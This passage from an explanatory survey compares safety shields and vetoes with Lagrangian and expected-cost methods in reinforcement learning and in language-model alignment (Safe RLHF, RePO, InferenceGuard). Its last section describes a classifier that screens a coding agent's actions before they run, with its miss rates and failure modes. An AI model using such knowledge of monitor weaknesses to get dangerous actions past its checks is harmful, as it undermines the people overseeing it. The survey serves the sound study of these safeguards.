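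Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, compare Lagrangian training with a wrapper that switches between a learned policy and a fallback controller. The wrapper isn't a veto on hazards. Its purpose is to make sure that the system reaches a target and stays there. But the comparison has the same structure, with a trusted controller on one side and a cost for failure on the other, and it shows how the gap changes as training goes on. The table gives the share of 100 trials that ended at the target, for policies from an early, a middle and a late stage of training:

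| Task | Wrapper, most cautious setting | Lagrangian training |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 100% / 100% / 100% | 0% / 70% / 100% |
| Cart and pole | 100% / 100% / 100% | 97% / 96% / 100% |
| Underwater vehicle | 100% / 100% / 100% | 1% / 100% / 100% |

On these tasks, Lagrangian training eventually caught up completely, but before then it could be useless. On the pendulum, for example, it never reached the target at the early stage.

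The fallback controller also reached the target in every trial when it ran alone, so the wrapper's perfect record cannot be credited to learning. The learned policy did improve the reward. With late-stage policies and the second most cautious setting, the wrapper scored −203 on the pendulum, compared with −373 for the fallback controller and −274 for Lagrangian training. Early policies, however, could lower the reward. On the underwater vehicle, the wrapper scored −1,148 with early policies in its most cautious setting, compared with −660 for the fallback controller alone.

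### Were these fair comparisons?

In most of these experiments, the side with the veto started out knowing more:

| Study | What the veto side had | What the rival had |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | A person's decisions about which actions to block | The same decisions, as penalties |
| Oh and colleagues | A fallback policy with two million steps of training, and in one version the simulator | Costs, or episodes that ended on failure |
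| Haroon and colleagues | A prediction of the tilt, and a controller that keeps its balance | The same prediction, as a cost |
| Könighofer and colleagues | A map and the possible moves of the second drone | Penalties for collisions |
| Malaniya and colleagues | A controller that always reached the target | A cost for missing the target |

Engineers compute a shield so that it allows no violations if the model is correct. Finding none in an experiment is therefore a check on the software, and little evidence of whether the approach is better. The experiments are more informative about what no theorem settles, such as how much reward the agent loses because of the veto and how long a penalised agent keeps failing.

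In the study by Haroon and colleagues, the veto method had a large head start. Its controller, used alone with the shortest hold, kept all three of the smaller systems stable. The veto agent therefore started with a complete solution to the safety problem and had to learn only how to save communication, while the Lagrangian agent also had to learn to balance.

Engineers often have a simulator or a backup controller, and it is reasonable to credit a method that uses them well, but expected-cost methods can use them too. If a filter can crash in a simulator for two million steps, CPO could train there for just as long before its violations are counted. An agent could also start from the backup controller and depart from it gradually, much as the algorithm by Liu and colleagues starts from a known safe policy. None of these studies tests an expected-cost method with this kind of help, so we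 can't tell from them how much of the advantage comes from the veto and how much from the knowledge behind it.

The Atari study is the most even comparison of the five in this respect. Both agents learned from the same person's judgement about the same catastrophes, both were penalised, and both began under human oversight. The main difference was whether catastrophic actions were blocked. The agent that was only penalised kept causing catastrophes, which is the best evidence here that the veto itself matters. However, the study dates from 2017, used a fixed multiplier, and tested for forgetting only in Pong. A learner that regularly goes back over old catastrophes might forget less.

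The choice of tasks also favors vetoes, because all five studies treat failure as something to eliminate. None measures how much reward a veto would give up where the company can tolerate two scrapes per shift. However, in a second demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, which included wind, the shield that allowed no risk earned less reward than those that allowed a little.

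## When does a veto fail to keep its guarantee?

Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model. If the model wrongly lists a state as harmless, the shield won't keep the agent out of that state. Outside a simulation, the model behind a veto always differs somewhat from the world. The rollout-based filter of Oh and colleagues had no violations, but it checked each action in the same simulator that then carried it out.

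A small error in the figures a shield relies on can break its guarantee. Suppose the warehouse robot's worn brakes slow it by 0.9 metres per second every second instead of 1. At 2 metres per second, it needs 2.2 metres to stop instead of 2. A shield that relies on the old braking rate lets it keep that speed until it is 2 metres from the worker, so it reaches the worker at about 0.6 metres per second.

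Minimum interference adds to the danger because a shield that forbids only what it must leaves no margin for error. A trained robot tends to go right up to the shield's limit, since speed earns reward. Engineers can add a margin, for example by assuming that the brakes are 20% weaker than measured. The robot must then start braking at 2.5 metres, and if the brakes are as strong as measured, it makes fewer deliveries than it safely could.

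Sensors are another source of error. If a camera misses a worker in dark overalls, the robot records the aisle as empty and the shield approves full speed, which would be right if the aisle were empty. As Könighofer and colleagues put it, a shield can make sure that the agent never reaches a state marked "collision", but not that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

Blind spots are easier to handle if the engineers know about them. When a shelf hides part of an aisle, the shield can track every place a worker might be and allow only actions that are safe for all of them. The robot then slows down at every blind corner, even when no one is there. Könighofer and colleagues note that finding the best policy under partial observation is hard or even undecidable, but that researchers have built cautious shields for non-trivial examples. These shields block some actions that are actually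 safe.

### When no safe action is left

A shield's proof applies only while the agent is inside the safe set. Worn brakes or an undetected worker can put the robot outside it, where there may be no safe action, so engineers need to choose a fallback in advance. Könighofer and colleagues suggest either a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or allowing only the safest action available. But braking is dangerous in the path of a forklift, and the ranking of actions by safety comes from the same model whose error may have caused the problem. If the starting state has no safe action, no shield exists, and Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirement where possible.

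*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield that tests the fallback before the agent needs it. The engineers supply a simple backup controller and a region that the system provably won't leave while that controller is running. Like the rollout-based filter of Oh and colleagues, the shield allows an action only if it predicts that the fallback could then take over safely, here by bringing the system into that region. The shield learns the dynamics from data with Gaussian processes, which give a margin of error with every prediction, and every state within that margin must avoid the hazards.

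In ten simulated tasks, the shielded agent committed some safety violations early in training, while its learned model was badly calibrated. The safety theorem assumes good calibration, so it doesn't cover that period. By the end of training, the agent had stopped committing violations.

A veto with a poor backup controller can keep its guarantee and still be useless. On one of the tasks, a hopping robot, the shield overrode the agent at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot earned 1,000 points for staying upright, while CPO earned 1,005 with a safety probability of 97.6%. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that performance depends critically on the backup controller and on the size of the region where it works.

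### Learned vetoes

Engineers who compute a shield from a model know to check the model, the sensors and the software. A learned veto can make mistakes in any situation, and engineers can't tell in advance which ones. In Road Runner, for example, nobody knew that the learned blocker missed the danger in one corner of the screen until the agent went there.

It seems natural to make an unreliable veto stricter, but this doesn't always help. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, compared a strict veto with a lenient one. Their agent adapts to a new task from the record of its recent experience, while its network stays frozen. Four learned critics predict how much cost an action will lead to over the rest of the episode, and the shield uses the highest prediction, $\hat Q$. The barrier is the remaining budget $B$ minus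 this prediction:

$$b(s,a) = B - \hat Q(s,a).$$

The hard version removes every action with a negative $b$. If that removes all of them, it picks the action with the lowest predicted cost. The soft version keeps all the actions but multiplies the weight of those with a negative $b$ by $e^{b}$, so an action that would exceed the limit by 1 keeps 37% of its weight.

Suppose the remaining budget is 3 and the robot can brake or swerve. The critics predict a cost of 4 for braking and 2 for swerving, but the true costs are 1 and 9. The hard version rules out braking, so the robot always swerves. If the two actions started with equal weights, the soft version would swerve 73% of the time and brake 27% of the time, which gives a lower average cost. With correct predictions, the hard version would have had the lower average cost.

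In most of the five tasks, the two versions performed about equally well. Hard blocking sometimes reduced both cost and return slightly, but on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it raised both. Kwon and colleagues conclude that hard blocking is "not automatically safer" when the learned barrier is wrong. They point out that the model predicted the next internal state 5 to 18 times less accurately on HalfCheetah than on the other tasks.

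That explanation is doubtful, because the shield doesn't use those state predictions when it chooses an action. The prediction errors also changed the estimated cost less on HalfCheetah than on any other task, though the scales differ between tasks. The cost critics may be the cause instead, since they failed a consistency check on about 30% of HalfCheetah steps. But they also failed it on 28% of steps in another task, where hard blocking did no harm. The braking example shows that the problem is possible in principle, but the experiment is only one case, and its cause is uncertain.

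With the soft shield, average cost stayed within budget at most settings but, more worryingly, the violations occurred when the budget was close to zero. A small error in predicted cost matters little when the budget is 20, but it can determine whether cost stays within a budget of 0. Kwon and colleagues describe their barrier as a soft risk signal and say that it doesn't certify safety.

### Allowing a little risk

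Even when the model is correct, every action may carry some risk. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of sensors and actuators, which fail rarely but sometimes with catastrophic results. A model in which they never fail is too optimistic. A shield that guards against the worst case has to treat failure as possible at any moment, and may then block every action.

A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if the agent can still keep the risk low afterwards. Let $m_h(s)$ be the lowest probability of reaching a failure state within $h$ steps from state $s$, if the agent does everything it can to stay safe. It equals 1 in failure states. Elsewhere $m_0(s) = 0$, and

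$$m_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, m_{h-1}(s').$$

The shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ if the sum for that action is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. The sums are again computed backward from the failures, but with probabilities instead of an opponent. This takes time proportional to the number of states, actions and steps.

The shield uses a finite horizon $h$ because small risks add up. A drone with an unavoidable 0.1% chance of failure at each step is certain to fail in the long run, so a shield with an infinite horizon would reject every action at any threshold below 1. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting $h$ to the length of the mission, the battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes. However, the horizon moves forward with each step, so limiting the risk over the next 20 steps to 5% doesn't limit the risk over a 200-step flight to 5%.

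One test of such shields used a drone that had to deliver a package between buildings. In each cell, the wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone downwind. The horizon was 20 steps, and the thresholds were 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

| Shield | Route the agent learned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | The shortest and narrowest path, close to a building | Most crashes |
| $\varepsilon = 0.05$ or $0.03$ | Between the buildings, slightly further from the walls | Fewer crashes, faster learning and the highest reward |
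| $\varepsilon = 0$ | All the way around the building | Fewest crashes, lower final reward |

Lower thresholds resulted in fewer crashes. Allowing a little risk gave the drone a much shorter route than banning all risk, and the drone also did better than an agent without a shield. Whether to allow that risk depends on how much harm a crash would do. A threshold of 0.05 may be sensible for a drone carrying a cheap package over an empty yard, but a drone flying over a school playground should take the longer route.

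### Four risky steps

The thresholds of 3% and 5% don't limit the probability of a crash per delivery, as Könighofer and colleagues show with a thought experiment. An agent must take four steps. At each step it can choose action A, which is safe, or action B, which leads to a failure state 10% of the time. The overall risk may be at most 10%, a limit the agent meets if it takes B no more than once.

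Should a shield allow B at the second step? If the agent takes B now and A from then on, it adds a risk of only 10%, so a shield that looks only forwards says yes. It gives the same answer at every other step, for the same reason. An agent that takes B four times therefore has a risk of

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%.$$

The shield evaluates each action as if the agent will behave as safely as possible from then on, but the agent keeps taking more risks.

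| Rule | When may the agent take B? | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Look only at the risk ahead | At every step | The overall limit, since the risk can reach 34% |
| Count earlier risks as well | Once | Simplicity and some freedom, since a past risk that did no harm can rule out a later action |
| Forbid B | Never | Useful actions, and in other problems all actions |

Könighofer and colleagues focus on the forward-looking rule and acknowledge its flaw. They say the rule that counts earlier risks tends to be conservative and hard to compute. Banning B works in this example, but in general such bans can leave the agent with no actions, even when safe policies exist.

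The forward-looking rule is still in use. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a shield without memory to keep the computation manageable, and notes that the shield therefore ignores accumulated past risk. The paper also notes that the agent may reach a state where the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and a drone flying through a gap has a 10% chance of ending in a cell where even the safest action has a 40% risk of a crash. The risk of flying through the gap is 4%, so the shield allows it. But one time in ten, the drone ends up where every action's risk exceeds the threshold, and it needs a fallback.

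Goodall and Belardinelli keep the overall limit by dividing it among the steps beforehand, as Paternain and colleagues do for expected costs. For the hopping robot, they allowed a risk of one in 10,000 at each of 1,000 steps, which adds up to at most 10%. But in the thought experiment, each of the four steps would get 2.5%, so the agent could never take B.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that the difficulty is general, because no shield of the usual kind can both enforce a limit on risk and leave every safe policy unchanged. The proof uses an example in which a coin toss sends a robot into the left or right aisle. In either aisle, the robot can drive safely or do something that is certain to fail. The limit on the probability of failure is 50%, so a policy that fails only in the left aisle is within the limit, and so is one that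 fails only in the right. But the shield's decisions depend only on the aisle the robot is in. If it leaves both of these policies unchanged, it must also leave unchanged a policy that fails in both aisles, which always fails. To enforce the limit, the shield therefore has to interfere with at least one safe policy.

Heck and colleagues also test shields that make different assumptions about the aisle the robot isn't in. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about that aisle. It is safe, but in their experiments it allowed no more actions than a shield that permits no risk. An optimistic shield assumes the best and tracks the risk the agent has taken so far. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, and its safety guarantee is weak. A third shield starts out strict and permits more actions one by one, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. It kept the guarantee and allowed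 considerably more actions, but it may have to store a very large number of past situations.

### Carrying the remaining risk in the state

The repair is to give the agent a risk allowance and make it part of the state. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call it the safety level, $q$. It is the highest probability of ever failing that the agent may still incur, and it starts at the overall limit $p$. Whenever the agent chooses how to act, it also assigns a safety level $q(s')$ to each state it might reach next. The shield imposes two conditions:

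$$\sum_a \pi(a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q(s') \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(s') \ge \beta(s') \text{ for every } s'.$$

Here $\beta(s')$ is the lowest achievable probability of ever failing from $s'$. The first condition prevents the agent from assigning more risk to the next states than its current safety level allows. The second prevents it from setting a safety level below $\beta(s')$, which no policy could meet. In a failure state $\beta$ is 1, so the safety level must also be 1.

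The overall guarantee follows in two lines. Stop the clock at the first failure, and let $q_t$ be the safety level at step $t$. The expected level never rises, and it is 1 in every run that has failed, so

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{failure by step } t) \le \mathbb{E}[q_t] \le p.$$

This is true for every $t$, so the guarantee needs no finite horizon. But it needs a policy whose risk of ever failing is at most $p$, and no such policy exists for the drone with an unavoidable risk at every step.

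In the thought experiment, the agent starts with a level of 0.1. Taking B fails 10% of the time, so the runs that survive continue with a level of 0, and the shield then forbids B. With a limit of 0.2, the first B would use 0.1, and the other 0.1 would be spread over the 90% of runs that survive, giving each a level of 0.111. The agent could take B again, which would leave 0.012, and then a third time with a probability of about 12%, for a total risk of exactly 20%. Sauté RL also carries a budget in the state, but it subtracts only cost that has already occurred, so an agent that took B without failing would have as much left as before.

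The safety level also avoids the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues, because the agent must commit before the coin toss. It can assign a level of 1 to the left aisle and 0 to the right, or the reverse, and the shield then enforces that choice. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that with exact values of $\beta$, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all policies within the limit.

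A shield that limits the probability of failure to $p$ combines the two approaches, because this limit is an expected-cost limit in which the first failure has a cost of 1 and nothing else has a cost. The shield enforces the constraint of a constrained MDP with a veto instead of a Lagrange multiplier. The limit therefore holds from the first episode of training, but the veto doesn't make it stricter, and the robot can still injure someone in a run that follows all the shield's rules. If the designer sets $p$ to zero, the shield is almost the same as the original one by Alshiekh and colleagues.

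Value iteration, the standard way to compute $\beta$, approaches the true value from below. If engineers stop it early, they underestimate the risk and the guarantee fails, even if their model is correct. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use variants that yield an upper bound.

The shield was compared with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on six small problems, including a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states relevant to safety. In another problem, an agent had to cross a bridge over lava with a risk of at most 1%, although 4% of its moves went in a random direction. The shielded agent stayed safe throughout training on every problem. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian seemed to learn the constraint, but neither achieved a high reward on all six. The shielded agent learned more slowly than an agent without any constraint, especially on the bridge, where the direct route was too risky. As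 in the earlier comparisons, the shield had information that the other two methods lacked, in this case the exact probabilities of every move that mattered for safety.

### When the probabilities are estimates

Engineers usually have to estimate such probabilities. Suppose they record 1,000 flights through a gap and a gust hits the drone in 20 of them. The obvious estimate is 2%, but the true figure could well be higher, and a shield built on 2% would then allow actions that are too risky.

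*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimate with a range that contains the true probability with high confidence. The shield has a violation budget, much like the safety level, that must be enough even if every probability takes the worst value in its range. With one standard formula and 99% confidence, the top of the range for the gust is 7.1% after 1,000 flights and 2.5% after 100,000 flights with the same share of gusts. The shield therefore starts out strict and loosens as data come in. In the paper's experiments, these shields stayed within the limit, while a leading method based on single estimates could violate it.

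The guarantee now gives 99% confidence that the probability of failure is within the limit. In the other 1% of cases, the ranges are wrong and the shield may allow too much risk on every shift and for every robot that uses it. Data alone also cannot establish a limit of zero here, because even if a gust never occurred in 100,000 flights, the range for its probability ends slightly above zero.

### A shield with a learned cost critic

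ProSh, which Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) introduced in *PROSH*, needs neither a model nor a simulator. It carries a risk budget $x$, the expected discounted cost that the agent may still incur. A learned critic $Q_b(s,a)$ estimates the lowest cost that can follow each action. The agent proposes a probability $P_a$ for each action and a budget $y_a$ to go with it. The shield requires

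$$y_a \ge Q_b(s,a) \text{ for every } a \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_a P_a\, y_a \le x.$$

If the proposal costs too much, the shield mixes in the action that the critic rates safest, with just enough probability to bring the average down to $x$. Suppose the warehouse robot has to choose one aisle for a whole shift. The narrow aisle leads to eight scrapes, the wide one to none, and the budget is two. If the robot proposes the narrow aisle, the shield replaces it with the wide one with probability

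$$\lambda = \frac{8-2}{8-0} = 0.75.$$

The robot then takes the narrow route in one shift out of four and averages two scrapes per shift. The veto is random, so it lets the robot exceed the budget on a given shift as long as this happens rarely enough.

The guarantee depends on the critic. *ProSh* (2026), a shorter version of the paper, states it as

$$J_C(\pi) \le x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c},$$

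where $x_0$ is the starting budget, $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for cost, and $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$ and an error of 0.05, the slack is 10, which is as large as the budget in most of the experiments. If injuries cost 1 and the robot's budget is 0.001, the error has to be below 0.000005 to keep the expected cost under twice the budget. At the start of training, when the critic knows nothing, the bound is practically empty. A designer can start with a smaller budget to allow for errors, but nobody can measure the largest error over states that the agent has never visited.

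ProSh also gives up some reward when outcomes are uncertain. Under the earlier shield, the agent could allow more risk in some possible next states than in others. ProSh gives each next state its estimated minimum risk plus an equal share of the remainder, even if the extra risk would earn far more in one state than in another. The proof that ProSh finds the best policy therefore covers only deterministic environments.

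Its inventors compared it with five other methods on six simulated tasks, with three training runs each. The five methods were CPO, FOCOPS, a version of Sauté RL, and two Lagrangian versions of TD3, one of them with a PID multiplier.

| Task and budget | Cost of ProSh during training | Reward of ProSh |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 10 | Under the limit throughout | Higher than CPO, FOCOPS and Sauté RL |
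| Hopper, 10 | Under the limit throughout | Similar to CPO and FOCOPS, lower than Sauté RL |
| Point robot circling, 10 | Under the limit after a short start | Similar to CPO and FOCOPS, higher than Sauté RL |
| Car circling, 10 | Under the limit after a short start | Very slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS |
| Point robot reaching goals, 5 | Under the limit on average, but not once the spread between runs is included | Lower than CPO and FOCOPS |
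| Car reaching goals, 5 | Same as for the point robot | Slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS |

Only Sauté RL was as safe as ProSh, and it earned almost no reward on the two goal tasks. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe the results on the first four tasks as "absolute safety", but the reported costs are only averages. The Lagrangian methods mostly failed to keep even their average costs within the limit. ProSh had no model that they lacked, so its win was fairer than those of most vetoes in earlier comparisons. ProSh had the most trouble reaching goals among hazards. Tetteh and Fleming couldn't make any expected-cost method safe in its worst episodes on that kind of task.

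## How is the choice made when language models are trained?

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it fits the description of an agent in an MDP. The state is the user's prompt plus the tokens so far, an action is the next token, and an episode is one answer. A failure might be an answer that helps someone commit a crime.

Developers commonly make such models helpful through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give the better answer a higher score $R$. The language model then trains to maximise

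$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. The second term keeps the new model close to the old one, and $\beta$ sets how close.

A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harm. Someone comparing a polite refusal with a thorough answer to a dangerous question must decide whether being helpful or avoiding harm matters more, and people disagree about this.

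### A second model for harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) turned RLHF into a constrained problem by separating judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers ranked answers once for each. They also marked each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

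The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the safety data train a cost model $C$, whose output is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. Dai and colleagues first write down the requirement they actually want, which is $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every prompt and every answer. They then replace it with a limit on the average,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[C(x,y)\right] + d \le 0,$$

because standard reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible answer. (Here $d$ is a safety margin, not a budget.) From there the method is PPO-Lagrangian. *BeaverTails* (2023) had applied the same algorithm to the same starting model, Alpaca-7B, a few months earlier.

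After three rounds of training, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of answers to the test prompts harmful, down from 53.08%. Part of the drop came from the data, because from the second round researchers attacked the model and added the prompts that had worked to the training set. The adjustable multiplier seems to have helped too. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none matched the adjustable multiplier on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

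### One quality at a time

Adjusting a multiplier during training is awkward for language models, because measurements of their safety are noisy and every adjustment means more training. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, avoid it by training for helpfulness first and safety second. If $r$ is the reward and $g$ is a safety score that is high for safe answers, the best policy for a given multiplier $\lambda$ is

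$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\; e^{\,\lambda g(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The first exponential is the effect of training for reward alone, and the second can be applied afterwards. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a frank answer or a cautious one. The frank answer has a reward of 2 and a safety score of −1, the cautious answer scores 1 on both, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are both 1. After training for reward, the model gives the frank answer 73% of the time. Training for safety then lowers this to 27%, the same as training for both at once.

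Every method with this objective leaves some probability on any answer that the original model could give, because the exponential in the formula is never zero. With $\lambda = 5$, the frank answer still appears about once in 8,100 attempts. No finite multiplier can satisfy an almost-sure constraint here, even with perfect training and perfect safety scores.

Wachi and colleagues choose the multiplier by training one model with a deliberately high value, then averaging its weights with those of the helpfulness-only model in whatever proportion works best. Their theory requires a policy that is strictly within the limit, which is easy to find because a model can refuse everything. GPT-4 judged their models more helpful and more harmless than Safe RLHF, but the constraint still applies to an average over prompts.

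### When safe answers pay for harmful ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem with limiting average cost across prompts "safety compensation". If a model's answer to one prompt has a cost of −10 and its answer to another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one of the two answers is harmful.

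The warehouse robot's costs were never negative, so under its budget of zero, one cost could not offset another. In Safe RLHF, harmless answers have negative costs, which offset the positive costs of harmful ones. Dai and colleagues train the cost model so that $1/(1+e^{-C})$ estimates the probability that an answer with cost $C$ is harmful. Lowering an answer's cost from −5 to −10 reduces that probability from 0.7% to 0.005%, which hardly matters, but it lets another answer's cost rise from 5 to 10 within the same budget.

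Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) removes the credit for safe answers by replacing $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$ in the penalty. In each training batch, it scores safe answers only on helpfulness and applies the penalty to unsafe ones. Because $\max(C, 0)$ is never negative and its limit is zero, the penalty weight can only rise. Peng and colleagues capped the weight at 15 for one model and 80 for the other to keep it from growing out of control.

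The methods were compared on two small models. A cost model scored answers to one set of prompts, and an answer counted as safe if its cost was at most zero. GPT-4o judged answers to a second, mostly different set.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
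| Alpaca-7B | Stepwise | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Stepwise | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

A model can meet a cost limit on average while many of its answers exceed it. Llama trained with Safe RLHF has an average cost well below zero, yet nearly a quarter of its answers are over the limit. In a separate test that began with a model already within the limit on average, about a third of each batch was still unsafe at the end of Safe RLHF training, while RePO left only a few unsafe answers per batch.

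The 96% for RePO is flattering, however, because it comes from the same cost model that RePO was trained against. The figure was 72% when measured with GPT-4o, which had no part in the training. The different prompts may explain some of that gap. The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca also came from the first of Dai and colleagues' three rounds and was not their best model.

### Other repairs since 2025

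A limit on average cost remains the usual starting point. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the objective of Dai and colleagues as standard, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends their method to multimodal models. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a proof of convergence, which the original lacked, and covers conversations that continue indefinitely. Other papers change how developers set the trade-off between reward and cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and weighs reward against cost while the model is writing.

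Two methods strengthen the constraint itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal assurance that the trained model meets its limit, and adds one that holds with a stated probability. This is still an assurance about average harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, look at the whole distribution of costs. They want the new model to be no worse than a reference model at every quantile, from its safest answers to its most harmful. Since that is hard to enforce directly, they require

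$$\int_0^1 \max\left(0,\; Q_{\text{ref}}(u) - Q_\pi(u)\right) du \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

where $Q(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of a model's answers do not exceed.

This substitute adds up the improvements and ignores anything that got worse. A model that lowered the cost of its safest 90% of answers by 2 and raised the cost of the worst 10% by 10 would score 1.8 and pass with $\kappa = 1.5$. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a positive score doesn't prove the new model is better throughout. They also offer a version that puts more weight on the most harmful answers, which discourages this kind of trade. In their experiments, the method produced less harmful answers than Safe RLHF and was about as helpful.

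OpenAI trained GPT-5 without an average limit. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, score each answer for helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$, both between 0 and 1, and use the product as the reward:

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A clearly unsafe answer earns no reward, however helpful it is, and safe answers to other prompts can't make up for it. A model can also earn reward by declining part of a request and offering something safe instead. In a controlled comparison with training that rewarded correct refusals, this method made answers safer when a request could have an innocent or a harmful purpose, while safety on openly malicious requests stayed about the same.

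When the reward is helpfulness multiplied by a safety score, the most a model can lose by giving an unsafe answer is the reward for that answer. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness of 1 but gets a safety score of zero 20% of the time, while a cautious answer has a helpfulness of 0.6 and always passes. The average reward is 0.8 for the full answer and 0.6 for the cautious one, so training favours the risky answer. A developer could reverse this by raising a Lagrange multiplier, but the product has no such setting. It also gives a disastrous answer the same reward as a useless one, zero.

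### "Almost surely" safe, according to a cost model

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, a system that controls what a trained model writes without changing the model. InferenceGuard tracks the remaining safety budget as the text is written, as Sauté RL does for robots. The model writes several possible continuations, a scorer keeps the most promising ones that seem likely to end within budget, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The scorer can be a small trained critic or can query the cost model directly.

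The theorem behind InferenceGuard extends the one for Sauté RL and, like it, requires an infinite penalty for going over budget. InferenceGuard uses a finite penalty and a limited number of continuations, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The system kept 91.04% of answers within budget with Alpaca-7B and 100% with Beaver-7B-v3, the model from the third round of Safe RLHF.

In these results, an answer counts as "safe" if its total cost, according to a learned cost model from Dai and colleagues, is at most 10. The same kind of score guides the search, so 100% shows that the search is good at finding answers that meet this limit, but it doesn't measure how often people would agree that they are safe. When Dai and colleagues tested a cost model trained on data from all three rounds, it matched the crowdworkers' safety labels 85.83% of the time. Even an almost-sure guarantee about such a score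 would not correct the cost model's mistakes. Ji and colleagues leave the problem of deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards to future work.

### Checking an agent's commands before they run

An output filter is a veto on text. A simple one reads the model's finished answer and withholds it if it looks harmful. InferenceGuard is one form of output filter. Dai and colleagues themselves recommend adding checks before and after the model answers.

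Software agents also need their actions checked, because a command can delete a database before anyone reads about it. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs commands and edits files on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission first, but users approved 93% of requests, and many had stopped reading them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement in which another language model, the classifier, checks actions before they run.

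Harmless operations such as reading a file skip the check, and so do edits inside the user's project, which are easy to undo. For everything else, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. A quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders only what the first blocked.

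| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can release blocked actions but can't block new ones, so it reduces false alarms and increases misses. Saunders and colleagues made the opposite choice for their Atari blocker, setting it to stop anything slightly suspicious. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

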